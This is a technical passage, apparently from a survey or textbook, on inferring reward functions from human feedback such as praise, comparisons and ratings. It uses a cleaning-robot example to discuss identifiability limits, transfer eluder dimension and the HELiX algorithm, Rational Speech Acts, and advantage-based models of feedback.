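| Exact score for each complete run | Shaping that adds nothing to any run's total |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping that adds the same constant to every total |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing about steps that can happen |
| Choices of an expert who makes random errors | Any shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
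| Choices of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative partly because one of the fragments can be empty. Comparing a fragment with an empty one fixes the reward's zero point, which the generous owner's remarks hide.

Noisy comparisons can also reveal more than perfect ones, because the error rate shows how far apart two runs are. If a person picks the worse run 40% of the time, the runs are close, and if they do so only 2% of the time, the runs are far apart. Someone who never makes a mistake shows only which run is better. However, the learner can measure the gap this way only if it knows how errors depend on the gap and sees the same comparison many times, and few owners will judge the same pair of runs that often.

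An expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which traces this limit to econometric work from 2002. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe economists who inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what the drivers would do if the tax fell. Like the robot with a newly buried desk, the economists needed preferences that hold in a situation the data didn't cover.

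Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that fits the original environment perfectly can take any value for an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome, and a reward limited to three shared features can vary far less. Even so, Larian and colleagues show that using features doesn't remove the problem.

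The test gives only a yes or a no, so feedback fails whether its ambiguity could lose the owner a tenth of a point or ruin the carpet. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead measure how much harm the ambiguity could do. For each action, they find the largest loss it could have under any reward that fits the feedback. They then choose the action whose largest loss is smallest, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task.

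Suppose only the owners with weights (2, 1, −3) and (0, 3, −1) remain, and the robot must either tidy the buried desk slowly or finish quickly. Tidying slowly loses 3 points if the robot has the second owner, and finishing quickly loses 1 point if it has the first. Finishing quickly is the robust choice because its worst-case loss is smaller, and the uninformativeness is 1. This measure needs no prior, which helps when there isn't one that people trust. But it counts an implausible owner as much as a likely one, so a robot that keeps strange rewards on its list will be very cautious.

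### When the rule behind the words is unknown

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wishes into choices or scores. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far people can depart from the standard models of behaviour before a learner draws false conclusions. They also cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones.

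*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the theory to people who give extra weight to whatever is immediate. An owner with a call in five minutes may praise the quick run, then regret the dusty carpet the next day. A robot that assumes the owner's preferences stay the same over time will put too much weight on speed.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can't learn its owner's wishes and habits together without making assumptions. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would ignore the reward and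 produce the same behaviour. This is true even if the observer can predict everything the person does, so observing them for longer doesn't help.

The same reasoning applies to remarks. An owner who says "good job" after tidy runs may like tidiness and speak sincerely, hate tidiness and always say the opposite of what they think, or have no preference and speak from habit. All three owners would say the same words on every occasion. The generous owner is a milder case of the same problem, in which the unknown habit is a single number.

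Choosing the simplest explanation of the remarks may not rule out absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very short. Once a program reproduces the owner's remarks, a few more symbols are enough to add that the owner wants nothing, or wants only to make exactly those remarks. A realistic account has to describe politeness, mood and forgetfulness, so Mindermann and Armstrong expect it to be longer.

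That expectation is the weakest part of the argument, and the paper presents it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. If people's wishes and habits of speech really are separate parts of what makes them talk, a realistic account may be long and still be the shortest one that produces the remarks. Physicists separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions in a similar way, and a comparable argument could be made against that separation. The contrary owner is harder to dismiss, because reversing both the wishes and the habit of speech takes only a few symbols, so simplicity can favour the sincere owner by a trivial amount at most.

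People do understand each other's praise, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. The cleaning robot's scoring program already relies on one, because giving "good" a positive number is right only if people speak well of what they like. This assumption is safe with most owners, but it comes from whoever built the word list, and no number of remarks could establish it.

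Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions would help. They simulated demonstrators with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrators' planning. They first trained one version on tasks with known rewards. Another version had no known rewards and relied on the assumption that the demonstrators were close to rational.

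| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators plan perfectly | 67% |
| Demonstrators make random errors | 80% |
| Some rewards are known | 90% |
| Demonstrators are close to rational | 86% |
| Nothing about rationality or known rewards | 3% |

The first two rows used the same kind of network, trained on a fixed model of the demonstrator. Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, and without either assumption the learner was barely better than useless, as the impossibility argument suggests. But the network planned inexactly. When the demonstrators planned perfectly, an exact model recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that had seen known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from inexact planning outweighed the gain from flexibility. Better networks should narrow that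 gap, but the learner would still need the assumptions.

As in the version with known rewards, the cleaning robot could sometimes know roughly what a run was worth to its owner before hearing their comment. For example, if the owner says "just the desk today, take as long as you like" before the run, their comment afterwards is evidence about how they give praise.

### Choosing the next run

More remarks on the same two runs won't close the open direction, but the robot decides what it does next, so it can choose a run that the remaining candidates would judge differently. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the expected information from a remark on a run with counts f is

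information = ½ ln(1 + f·Σf / σ²)

The quantity f·Σf is the variance of the robot's own prediction for the run, and σ² is the noise in the owner's score. A remark teaches the robot most when it is unsure what the run is worth and the owner's tone is a reliable guide. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Nothing in the formula depends on what the owner will say, so the robot can rank its options in advance. After the first two afternoons they look like this:

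| Next run | f | f·Σf | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first run | (1, 1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Desk only, slowly | (1, 0, 0) | 1.54 | 0.47 |
| Finish quickly, nothing else | (0, 1, 0) | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | 2.15 | 0.57 |
| Vacuum quickly, leave the desk | (0, 1, 1) | 5.54 | 0.94 |

Vacuuming quickly gives three times as much information as repeating the first run. The owner with weights (2, 1, −3) would value it at −2 and the owner with weights (0, 3, −1) at +2, so a single remark may tell them apart. Vacuuming quickly also helps most with the buried desk, reducing the variance of the difference between speed and desk from 5.8 to 1.6.

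Vacuuming quickly is currently estimated to give the owner 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 for repeating the first run. Trying the quick run to learn more about the reward would therefore lose the owner about two points. That makes sense if the robot will clean the same room for years, but much less sense if it is leaving soon.

Vacuuming quickly has two features, like both earlier runs, so a remark on it can't show whether the owner is generous. Suppose the robot treats the owner's generosity as a fourth unknown, with mean 0 and variance 4, and has heard one remark on each of the three two-feature runs. Staying in the dock is then its most informative next step, because a remark on that would yield 0.60 nats, compared with 0.31 for repeating any of the three runs. If the owner says "good job" when the robot has done nothing, the robot learns a lot about how to interpret their other compliments.

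Larian and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing environments. Their algorithm lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until the list is covered. It picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. In tests on small grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, the learned rewards led to no loss in layouts the learner had never seen, while the same amount of feedback picked at random led to clear losses.

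A result in a grid world with lava shows that the choice of runs can matter more than the form of the feedback. In theory, unlimited comparisons constrain the reward more than any other feedback the researchers studied. But when they picked pairs of runs at random, the two runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about the weight on lava, which was the largest. Emergency stops did better because they tended to come just before the lava. The algorithm assumes a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes an error, and no owner meets that standard. The cleaning robot can still use the part of the algorithm that needs only feature counts, and look for runs that differ from those already judged.

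### Adding a second kind of evidence

Sometimes the robot can't choose an informative run, for example because the owner forbids vacuuming in the evening or the desk needs tidying every day. A different kind of feedback can then supply what praise leaves out. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out something the other allows. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguity in a single fixed environment, so collecting several kinds of feedback may not reduce it.

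For the cleaning robot, the descriptive remark "I like a tidy desk" would have the target (1, 0, 0). This target is not a combination of the first two runs, so the remark would settle the direction they leave open. After the owner has judged all three two-feature runs, the remark can also reveal generosity in the owner's praise, as long as the owner doesn't exaggerate descriptions as much as praise.

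Combining different kinds of feedback takes care, because a rating of 4 and a press of the stop button have no common scale. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) infer reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They give each kind of feedback its own formula for how likely it is under a given reward, then multiply the likelihoods to get one posterior, so no engineer has to decide how many ratings equal one demonstration. They approximate the posterior with neural networks.

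For ratings, the kind most like "good job", the chance of a rating k for a run worth R is

P(k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where F is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the cutpoints ψ mark where one rating gives way to the next. The method learns the cutpoints, so it doesn't assume that the step from "okay" to "good" is as large as the step from "good" to "great". This suits words better than fixed sentiment scores do. It doesn't solve the generosity problem, though. Adding the same constant to every run's worth and every cutpoint leaves the formula unchanged, so ratings alone can't show whether an owner is pleased or merely has low standards.

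Baur and colleagues trained agents on the inferred rewards and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 95 |
| Lunar lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 94 |

The combination did well everywhere, but it also had more feedback to learn from. When the researchers held the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous control tasks. In the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better. An owner who is willing to give only a few remarks may therefore do better to stick to an informative kind than to mix several.

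A second kind of evidence also protects against a wrong model of the owner. In two of the grids, Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without signalling this to the learner. With bad ratings, comparisons or stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance. With bad demonstrations it kept between 38% and 50%, so the protection depends on which source fails. All the feedback was simulated, with errors that follow a formula. A real owner in a good mood may be generous in both ratings and comparisons, and then both sources would mislead the robot.

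A question can sometimes substitute for a second kind of feedback. After a run, the robot could ask, "Would you rather I had stayed in the dock?" The answer compares the run with doing nothing, so any constant the owner adds to both judgements cancels out. One answer shows only whether the run's reward is above or below zero, but answers about several different runs would begin to show how much of the owner's praise comes from kindness.

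## Measuring how much a remark narrows the possibilities

One kind of remark may reveal the owner's weights after three runs, and another only after thousands. Xu and colleagues give a formal account of this difference. They study learning from language feedback, a setting that *LLF-Bench* (2023) introduced as a collection of test tasks. The learner acts, reads a comment and acts again, without ever seeing a reward.

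### Learning when the reward stays hidden

In each round the learner picks an action from a finite set. For the cleaning robot, an action is a whole run. The action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a piece of text given in response. Regret is the total reward the learner has missed by not taking the best action every time. Learning succeeds if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

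Each of the learner's hypotheses is a text detailed enough to determine the reward for every action and the feedback it would get. For the robot, one hypothesis might be: "This owner values a tidy desk at 2 and everything else at 0, and says 'good job' after 90% of runs worth 2 and 30% of runs worth 0." A text can also describe preferences that the robot's three weights can't express, such as valuing vacuuming only after the desk is clear.

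The theory makes three assumptions. First, the true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out from any candidate what each action would be worth. Second, the learner has a hypothesis verifier, which takes an action, a remark and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that over many remarks on an action, no hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one.

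A verifier can show that a hypothesis is wrong but not that it is right, much like a software test. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0%, 10% or 50%. The learner guesses heads or tails and hears "match" or "miss". Their verifier penalises a hypothesis only if the reply would be impossible under it. If the learner guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier rejects the 0% hypothesis and keeps the other two. A fuller reply, such as a hint that the coin favours tails, could let a better verifier reject more hypotheses.

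This verifier is cruder than it needs to be. Both the 10% coin and the fair one could produce any series of matches and misses, so the verifier can never tell them apart, although someone who counted the heads could. How much a remark narrows the possibilities therefore depends on the verifier as well as the words. Xu and colleagues don't require the learner to predict what the owner will say, but building a verifier for "good job" takes much of the knowledge that prediction would.

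### How long a learner can stay unsure

Xu and colleagues call their measure of difficulty the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action is taken, two hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far still assign that action different rewards. If the dimension is small, a few remarks are enough to determine the rewards of all the other actions.

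The precise definition needs a tolerance ε for small differences. Let ℓ(a, o, η) be the penalty for hypothesis η when action a draws remark o, and let r_η(a) be the reward that a earns under η. If another hypothesis η′ is true, the extra penalty for η on action a is

extra(a) = E[ℓ(a, o, η)] − ℓ_min(a)

The average E runs over the remarks that η′ would produce, and ℓ_min(a) is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis has on those remarks. Action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair η and η′,

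extra(a₁) + … + extra(aₙ) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

A new action depends on the earlier ones if any two hypotheses that the earlier remarks barely separate also nearly agree about it. Otherwise, it is independent of them. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of the ones before it, at a single tolerance of at least ε.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the original eluder dimension for learners that observe their rewards. It uses squared differences in reward in place of the extra penalties. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) contrasts it with the VC dimension, the standard measure of how much data a learner needs to make good predictions. If only one of n actions gives a reward, and it could be any of them, the VC dimension is 1 and the eluder dimension is n. A learner can predict zero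 reward for randomly chosen actions and rarely be wrong, but it may have to try almost every action to find the one that gives the reward.

If the owner's remarks are random text, the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. The remarks provide no evidence against any hypothesis, so when two hypotheses assign different rewards to a run, no number of remarks on it will help decide between them.

The robot can't learn what its owner values from remarks if the owner says "good job" after every run, whatever the robot did. Suppose that each day the robot must either tidy the buried desk slowly or finish quickly, and the owner values only the desk or only speed, at 2 points. The remarks are the same in both cases, so they can't help the robot adapt. If it tidies on a share p of the days, it loses an average of 2(1 − p) points a day with an owner who values the desk and 2p with one who values speed.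 The two losses add up to 2, so it must lose at least 1 point a day with one of these owners.

Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, call such problems hopeless. Partial monitoring is an older theory of learners that receive signals instead of rewards, but know how the two are related. Every problem with finitely many actions in their linear version belongs to one of four classes. Over n rounds, the best achievable regret is zero in trivial problems, grows roughly as √n in easy ones and n^(2/3) in hard ones, and grows in proportion to n in hopeless ones.

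### What detail in a remark is worth

Xu and colleagues' puzzle has five hidden reasoning steps with ten options each, which gives 100,000 possible answers. Suppose the first attempt gets steps one and two right and step three wrong.

| Feedback | Answers still possible after this attempt | How the transfer eluder dimension scales | Scaling term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | 99,999 | options^steps | 100,000 |
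| The place of the first error | 900 | options × steps | 50 |
| A correction of the first error | 100 | steps | 5 |
| The full answer | 1 | constant | 1 |

When the learner hears that the first error is at step three, it knows the first two steps are correct. Nine options remain for the third step and ten for each of the two after it, which leaves 900 possible answers. The last column shows how the difficulty scales and isn't an exact count. For example, when the feedback gives the location of the first error, the proof gives an upper limit of 51.

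A bare "good" or "bad" belongs in the first row. *LLF-Bench* lists five types of feedback: an evaluation of current performance, an explanation of what was desirable in a past action, an explanation of what was undesirable, a suggestion of what to do next, and a suggestion of what to avoid. "Bad" is only an evaluation, and in the puzzle it rules out one answer out of 100,000. "Good" would end the search, but the learner would hear it only after guessing the right answer.

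The cleaning robot has an easier problem because its rewards are additive. If the owner's remarks gave the exact value of each run, the dimension would be 3, the highest rank that three features allow, no matter how many runs are possible.

Vague praise slows learning far more when the owner's wishes are all or nothing. Xu and colleagues consider a learner that must guess a hidden string of yes-or-no settings and earns a reward only if every setting is right. With 20 settings, a learner told only whether the whole guess is "right" or "wrong" faces about a million possibilities. If the feedback covers each setting separately, the transfer eluder dimension is 1.

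*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) tested a similar contrast using the code-breaking game Mastermind with three hidden colours. The learner searches for a user's hidden requirements by testing candidates one at a time. In one version, feedback can only contradict the candidate under test. In the other, it can also name a requirement that the attempt violated. Naming a violated requirement helped much more when there were many candidates. With 9 candidate requirements, both versions always succeeded, the first after about 9 tests and the second after about 4. With 60 candidates, the first succeeded 74% of the time after about 51 tests, and the second 99% of the time after about 18.

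### When praise is as good as a score

Xu and colleagues call feedback discriminative if the verifier can detect any difference in reward. Formally, there must be a constant C such that, for the true hypothesis η, every alternative η′ and every action a,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × (extra penalty for η′ on a)

The transfer eluder dimension, with all penalties multiplied by C, is then provably no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for the same rewards. By this measure, learning from the words is no harder than learning from the rewards, and further detail in the words can only make it easier.

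Even "good job" can meet this condition. Suppose the owner says it after 90% of runs worth 2 and 30% of runs worth nothing, with those rewards rescaled to 1 and 0. Let the penalty be the squared difference between what the owner did (1 for "good job", 0 for anything else) and the probability of "good job" under the hypothesis. A hypothesis that confuses the two rewards has an average extra penalty of (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 per remark, so C is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If the owner instead says "good job" after 95% of the good runs and 90% of the worthless ones, C is 400. That feedback is still discriminative, but the robot needs many more remarks. If the two percentages are equal, no value of C satisfies the condition.

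Some useful feedback isn't discriminative. A demonstration can show the robot the best run without revealing how good the other runs are, and a comparison of two runs doesn't show whether either was any good. A learner that kept only the reward information in such feedback would lose most of what makes the feedback useful.

### How HELiX chooses what to do

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built on this theory, repeats three steps:

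1. Keep the hypotheses whose average penalty is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts for any action, and take that action.

In the second step, the learner uses the same largest-loss calculation as Lazzati and Metelli, and stops exploring when the smallest such loss is zero. In the third step, the learner acts optimistically. If its optimistic prediction is right, it earns a high reward, and if the prediction is wrong, the remark should usually count against the hypothesis that produced it.

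Suppose the robot has time for two of its three features, and earlier remarks have ruled out an owner who cares only about vacuuming. Three possible owners remain: one values only the desk, one values only speed, and one values both equally. Tidying the desk quickly is worth 2 to all three, and no other run is worth more to any of them, so the robot can stop exploring without knowing which owner it has. When the desk is buried, the possible owners disagree, and each option is worth 2 to one of them, so the robot tries either option and listens to the response.

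Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of HELiX after T rounds is at most about

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N counts the hypotheses that the verifier can meaningfully tell apart. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so a very long list of hypotheses raises it only slightly. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. If the penalty is a squared error, as in the "good job" example, the bound on total regret improves to about √(T × d × log N), and halving the average takes only 4 times as many rounds.

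The general bound is loose. A learner can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds d². In the five-step puzzle with right-or-wrong feedback, that takes ten billion rounds, although a learner could try all 100,000 answers. The formula is better for comparing kinds of feedback than for predicting how many remarks an owner will have to make.

To apply HELiX to language models, Xu and colleagues used the model's written thoughts as hypotheses. At each turn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from 2024, proposed three thoughts that fit the feedback so far, and one action for each. It then scored every action under every thought. If one action scored highest under all three thoughts, the program took that action. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest single score. The baseline was the same model producing one thought and one action per turn.

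The tests used two games. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and was told whether each shot hit. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to open the safe squares on a grid, and each opened square showed how many mines were next to it. HELiX collected more hidden reward than the baseline in both games, with a large advantage in Minesweeper, where gathering information is essential. It also beat a version without the consensus step.

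The optimistic step worked less neatly in practice than in the theory. The model proposed each action as the best one for a particular thought, so most actions scored close to 1 under at least one thought, and ties were common. The program broke ties by choosing the action the model had written first. A variant that compared each action's score with the scores of random actions did better than the standard version.

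HELiX used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the baseline, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Neither game tests praise as vague as "good job"; a hit at a known square is much more specific.

### Where the guarantees stop

A large transfer eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. With the crude verifier, the coin game has an infinite dimension, because each guess has a different chance of success with the 10% coin than with the fair coin, and the verifier's feedback never distinguishes the two. But guessing tails is a best action for all three coins, so HELiX would guess tails as soon as it checked for consensus and never lose anything. Xu and colleagues give a similar example, in which the feedback states the best action but the rewards could be anything. The ordinary eluder dimension can also overstate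 difficulty. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponentially large even when a single artificial neuron computes the reward, although a different algorithm can do better.

Nobody can calculate the dimension for a language model in use, because nobody knows every hypothesis the model might consider or the penalty it would give each one. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the dimension as a tool for analysis. A chatbot developer can't use it to work out how many complaints the system needs before it understands a user. Tayal and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient. They suggest modelling critics as noisy sources with a limited error rate, which researchers could estimate using benchmarks.

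Those errors matter because HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has dropped. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates in about 96% of steps. Li and colleagues had worse results on a film recommendation task, where success fell from 57% to 21% when a language model replaced a rule-based judge in deciding whether comments contradicted a requirement. Testing a requirement several times before accepting it helped with a different error, the extraction of wrong requirements from comments. When half the extracted requirements were wrong, this method still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8% for the best method that accepted requirements immediately.

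Random misreadings do limited damage, because they don't favour a false hypothesis on average. Systematic bias is worse, because it can leave the true hypothesis with a higher average penalty than a false one. If that gap can be as large as Δ, the upper bound on regret gains a term that grows every round at a rate of order √Δ, so the theory no longer guarantees that average regret will approach zero.

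Adding more biased speakers may not help. In a proof from *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), one of two options is slightly better, but every source answers at random, so the learner can't tell which one it is, however many sources it consults. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on matching users with language models, has a milder result for comments that supplement comparisons, where a misleading comment raises the limit on regret by at most as much as an equally strong informative comment lowers it.

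The generous owner, who has weights (0, −1, −5) and adds 4 to every score, shows how bias misleads the robot. Tidying the desk quickly is worth −1 to this owner but scores 3. If the penalty is the squared gap between score and worth, the true weights have a penalty of 16 before rescaling and the honest owner's weights, (2, 1, −3), have a penalty of 0, so the robot would discard the true weights. A polite owner who praises everything causes the same kind of error.

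The robot can restore the unbiasedness assumption by including the habit in the hypothesis: "This owner has weights (0, −1, −5) and adds 4 to every score." But HELiX can still fail. Suppose the only remaining hypotheses are this generous owner and the honest one. The highest reward under either hypothesis is 3, for tidying the desk quickly if the owner is honest, so the robot chooses that run. Both owners would give it a score of 3, so the robot learns nothing and chooses it again every day. If the owner is the generous one, the run is actually worth −1, a point less than staying in the dock.

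Kirschner and colleagues note that optimism fails in some problems that a learner could solve. They recommend information-directed sampling, which chooses actions by weighing the square of the expected loss against the information gained. Here it would favour tidying the desk slowly. If the two owners are equally likely, tidying slowly and tidying quickly both have an expected loss of half a point, but the score for tidying slowly would reveal which owner gave it, since the honest one would give 2 and the generous one 4.

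## Modelling how people choose evaluative words

The table of four candidate owners is based on an assumed 90% chance of "good job" after a run worth 2 and a 30% chance after a worthless one. Numbers like these come from a speaker model, a probability distribution over what a person would say, given their reward and what they saw. The robot uses this model to infer the weights from the owner's words. To build one, an engineer has to decide which other words the owner could have used, what the praise measured, and how much of it was kindness.

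### Working back from the words a speaker passed over

If a friend says "I ate some of the cookies", most people conclude that some are left, although the sentence is also true if the friend ate them all. Sumers and colleagues use this example to explain Rational Speech Acts, a framework that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman set out in 2012. The listener reasons that a friend who had finished the cookies would have said "all", because that is more precise.

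The framework splits this reasoning between three models. The literal listener knows only which situations each word is true of. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer. The pragmatic listener asks which situation would have made such a speaker choose the word. For a word u and a quality level q, the formulas are

L₀(q | u) ∝ truth(u, q) × P(q)

S₁(u | q) ∝ L₀(q | u)^β

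L₁(q | u) ∝ S₁(u | q) × P(q)

The number β is the speaker's sharpness. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most informative word.

Suppose the robot's runs fall into three equally likely quality levels. "Fine" is true of all three, "good" of the top two, and "excellent" only of the top one. After a top-level run, "fine" would lead the literal listener to give the right level a probability of 1/3, "good" 1/2 and "excellent" 1. With a sharpness of 1, the speaker uses the words in proportion to these probabilities, so it chooses them 18%, 27% and 55% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for every level and what the pragmatic listener concludes from each word.

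| Level of the run | Chance of "fine" | Chance of "good" | Chance of "excellent" | Belief after "fine" | Belief after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Middle | 40% | 60% | 0% | 25% | 69% |
| Top | 18% | 27% | 55% | 11% | 31% |

The literal listener learns nothing from "fine", but the pragmatic listener treats it as evidence of a poor run, because an owner who had seen a better one would probably have used a warmer word. A sharper speaker makes this inference stronger. With β = 4, the pragmatic listener assigns 85% probability to the lowest level after hearing "fine" and 93% to the middle level after hearing "good".

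The result also depends on which words the owner uses. If a reserved owner never says "excellent", "good" is the best word available for both the middle and the top level, so the robot should consider the two levels equally likely after hearing it. An engineer can also include silence as an option, so that the robot can learn from it too.

To infer the weights from the levels, the robot works out how each candidate owner would rate the run. For the four candidates from the first afternoon, assume that a run worth 0 is at the lowest level and a run worth 2 is at the top. If the owner says "fine", a literal robot keeps each candidate at 25%. A pragmatic robot raises vacuuming-only to 65% and lowers each of the other three to 12%. It still can't choose between those three, so reasoning about word choice helps the robot estimate how good the run was, but not identify which feature made it good.

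### What praise measures

So far the owner's words have described the worth of the run itself. TAMER, the framework by Knox and Stone that predicts a trainer's approval, works in a similar way, because it expects the same action in the same situation to earn the same feedback however the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour. They model feedback as the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

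A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. An action that is better than usual has a positive advantage, even if it is far from the best.

The yardstick could also be the most recent run, so that praise measures improvement. The cleaning robot's regression can express all of these readings by changing the target of the remark. Suppose the robot usually tidies the desk slowly, f = (1, 0, 0), but yesterday it vacuumed quickly and left the desk, f = (0, 1, 1). Today it tidies the desk quickly, f = (1, 1, 0), and hears a "good job" that scores +3. Starting from the same bell curves as before, the robot would learn these weights:

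| What the praise measures | Target | Desk | Speed | Vacuum | Choice when the desk is buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of today's run | (1, 1, 0) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | Either run |
| Advantage over the usual run | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2.40 | 0 | Finish quickly |
| Improvement on yesterday's run | (1, 0, −1) | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | Tidy slowly |

The same two words lead to three different sets of weights and three different recommendations. Under the advantage reading, the desk gets no credit because the robot usually tidies it. The owner may love a tidy desk, but the robot can learn this only from remarks made on days when it skips the desk.

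MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on earlier behaviour by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In two practice rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on which group the person was in. In the third round, the dog took the acceptable route for all groups, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that round.

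| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

A learner that took these ratings as the worth of the step would infer a different value from each group. But advantage doesn't fit the ratings perfectly either. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, and these dogs got the lowest average rating, although their difference from the good dogs could be due to chance. People seem to have combined a comparison with some judgement of the step itself. The experiment also can't separate advantage from improvement, because each dog did the same thing in both practice rounds, so its usual and latest behaviour were identical.

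The advantage reading explains why trainers praise less as a learner improves. Once the robot tidies quickly every day, doing so is no better than usual, so the owner stops praising it. A robot that takes praise to measure an action's worth will conclude that the owner no longer cares about tidying. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot trained with TAMER. They taught it to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered its estimate of what staying was worth.

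Their own algorithm, COACH, doesn't have this problem because it treats any positive feedback as a reason to repeat an action. It learned all five behaviours they tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit the algorithm. COACH also adjusts behaviour directly, without estimating a reward. To recover weights, the robot has to use the advantage as the regression target, as in the table, which requires knowing what the owner regards as usual. For example, an owner who has been away for a week may be comparing today's run with last month's.

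*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) relies on the advantage averaging to zero over the learner's own choices. If an owner's remarks on ordinary days average well above zero, either the praise doesn't measure advantage or the owner is inflating it out of kindness.

### Praise as a message

An owner may also use praise to mark a choice as correct, rather than as a reward for the robot to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, distinguished these two uses with positive reward cycles, which are loops that a learner can repeat to keep gaining reward. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that takes biscuits as a sign of the right direction will soon reach the door, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible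 will walk back and forth on the path all day. Someone who expects the learner to maximise rewards should therefore avoid creating such a cycle.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs. Thirty-six of them created at least one loop that would reward a dog for continuing to walk in circles. The researchers checked this partly against each person's judgement of which combinations of treats and scoldings a dog would enjoy. The result was similar when the feedback was purely physical, from shocks to biscuits (36 of 40 people created loops), or purely verbal, from harsh scolding to strong praise (35 of 40).

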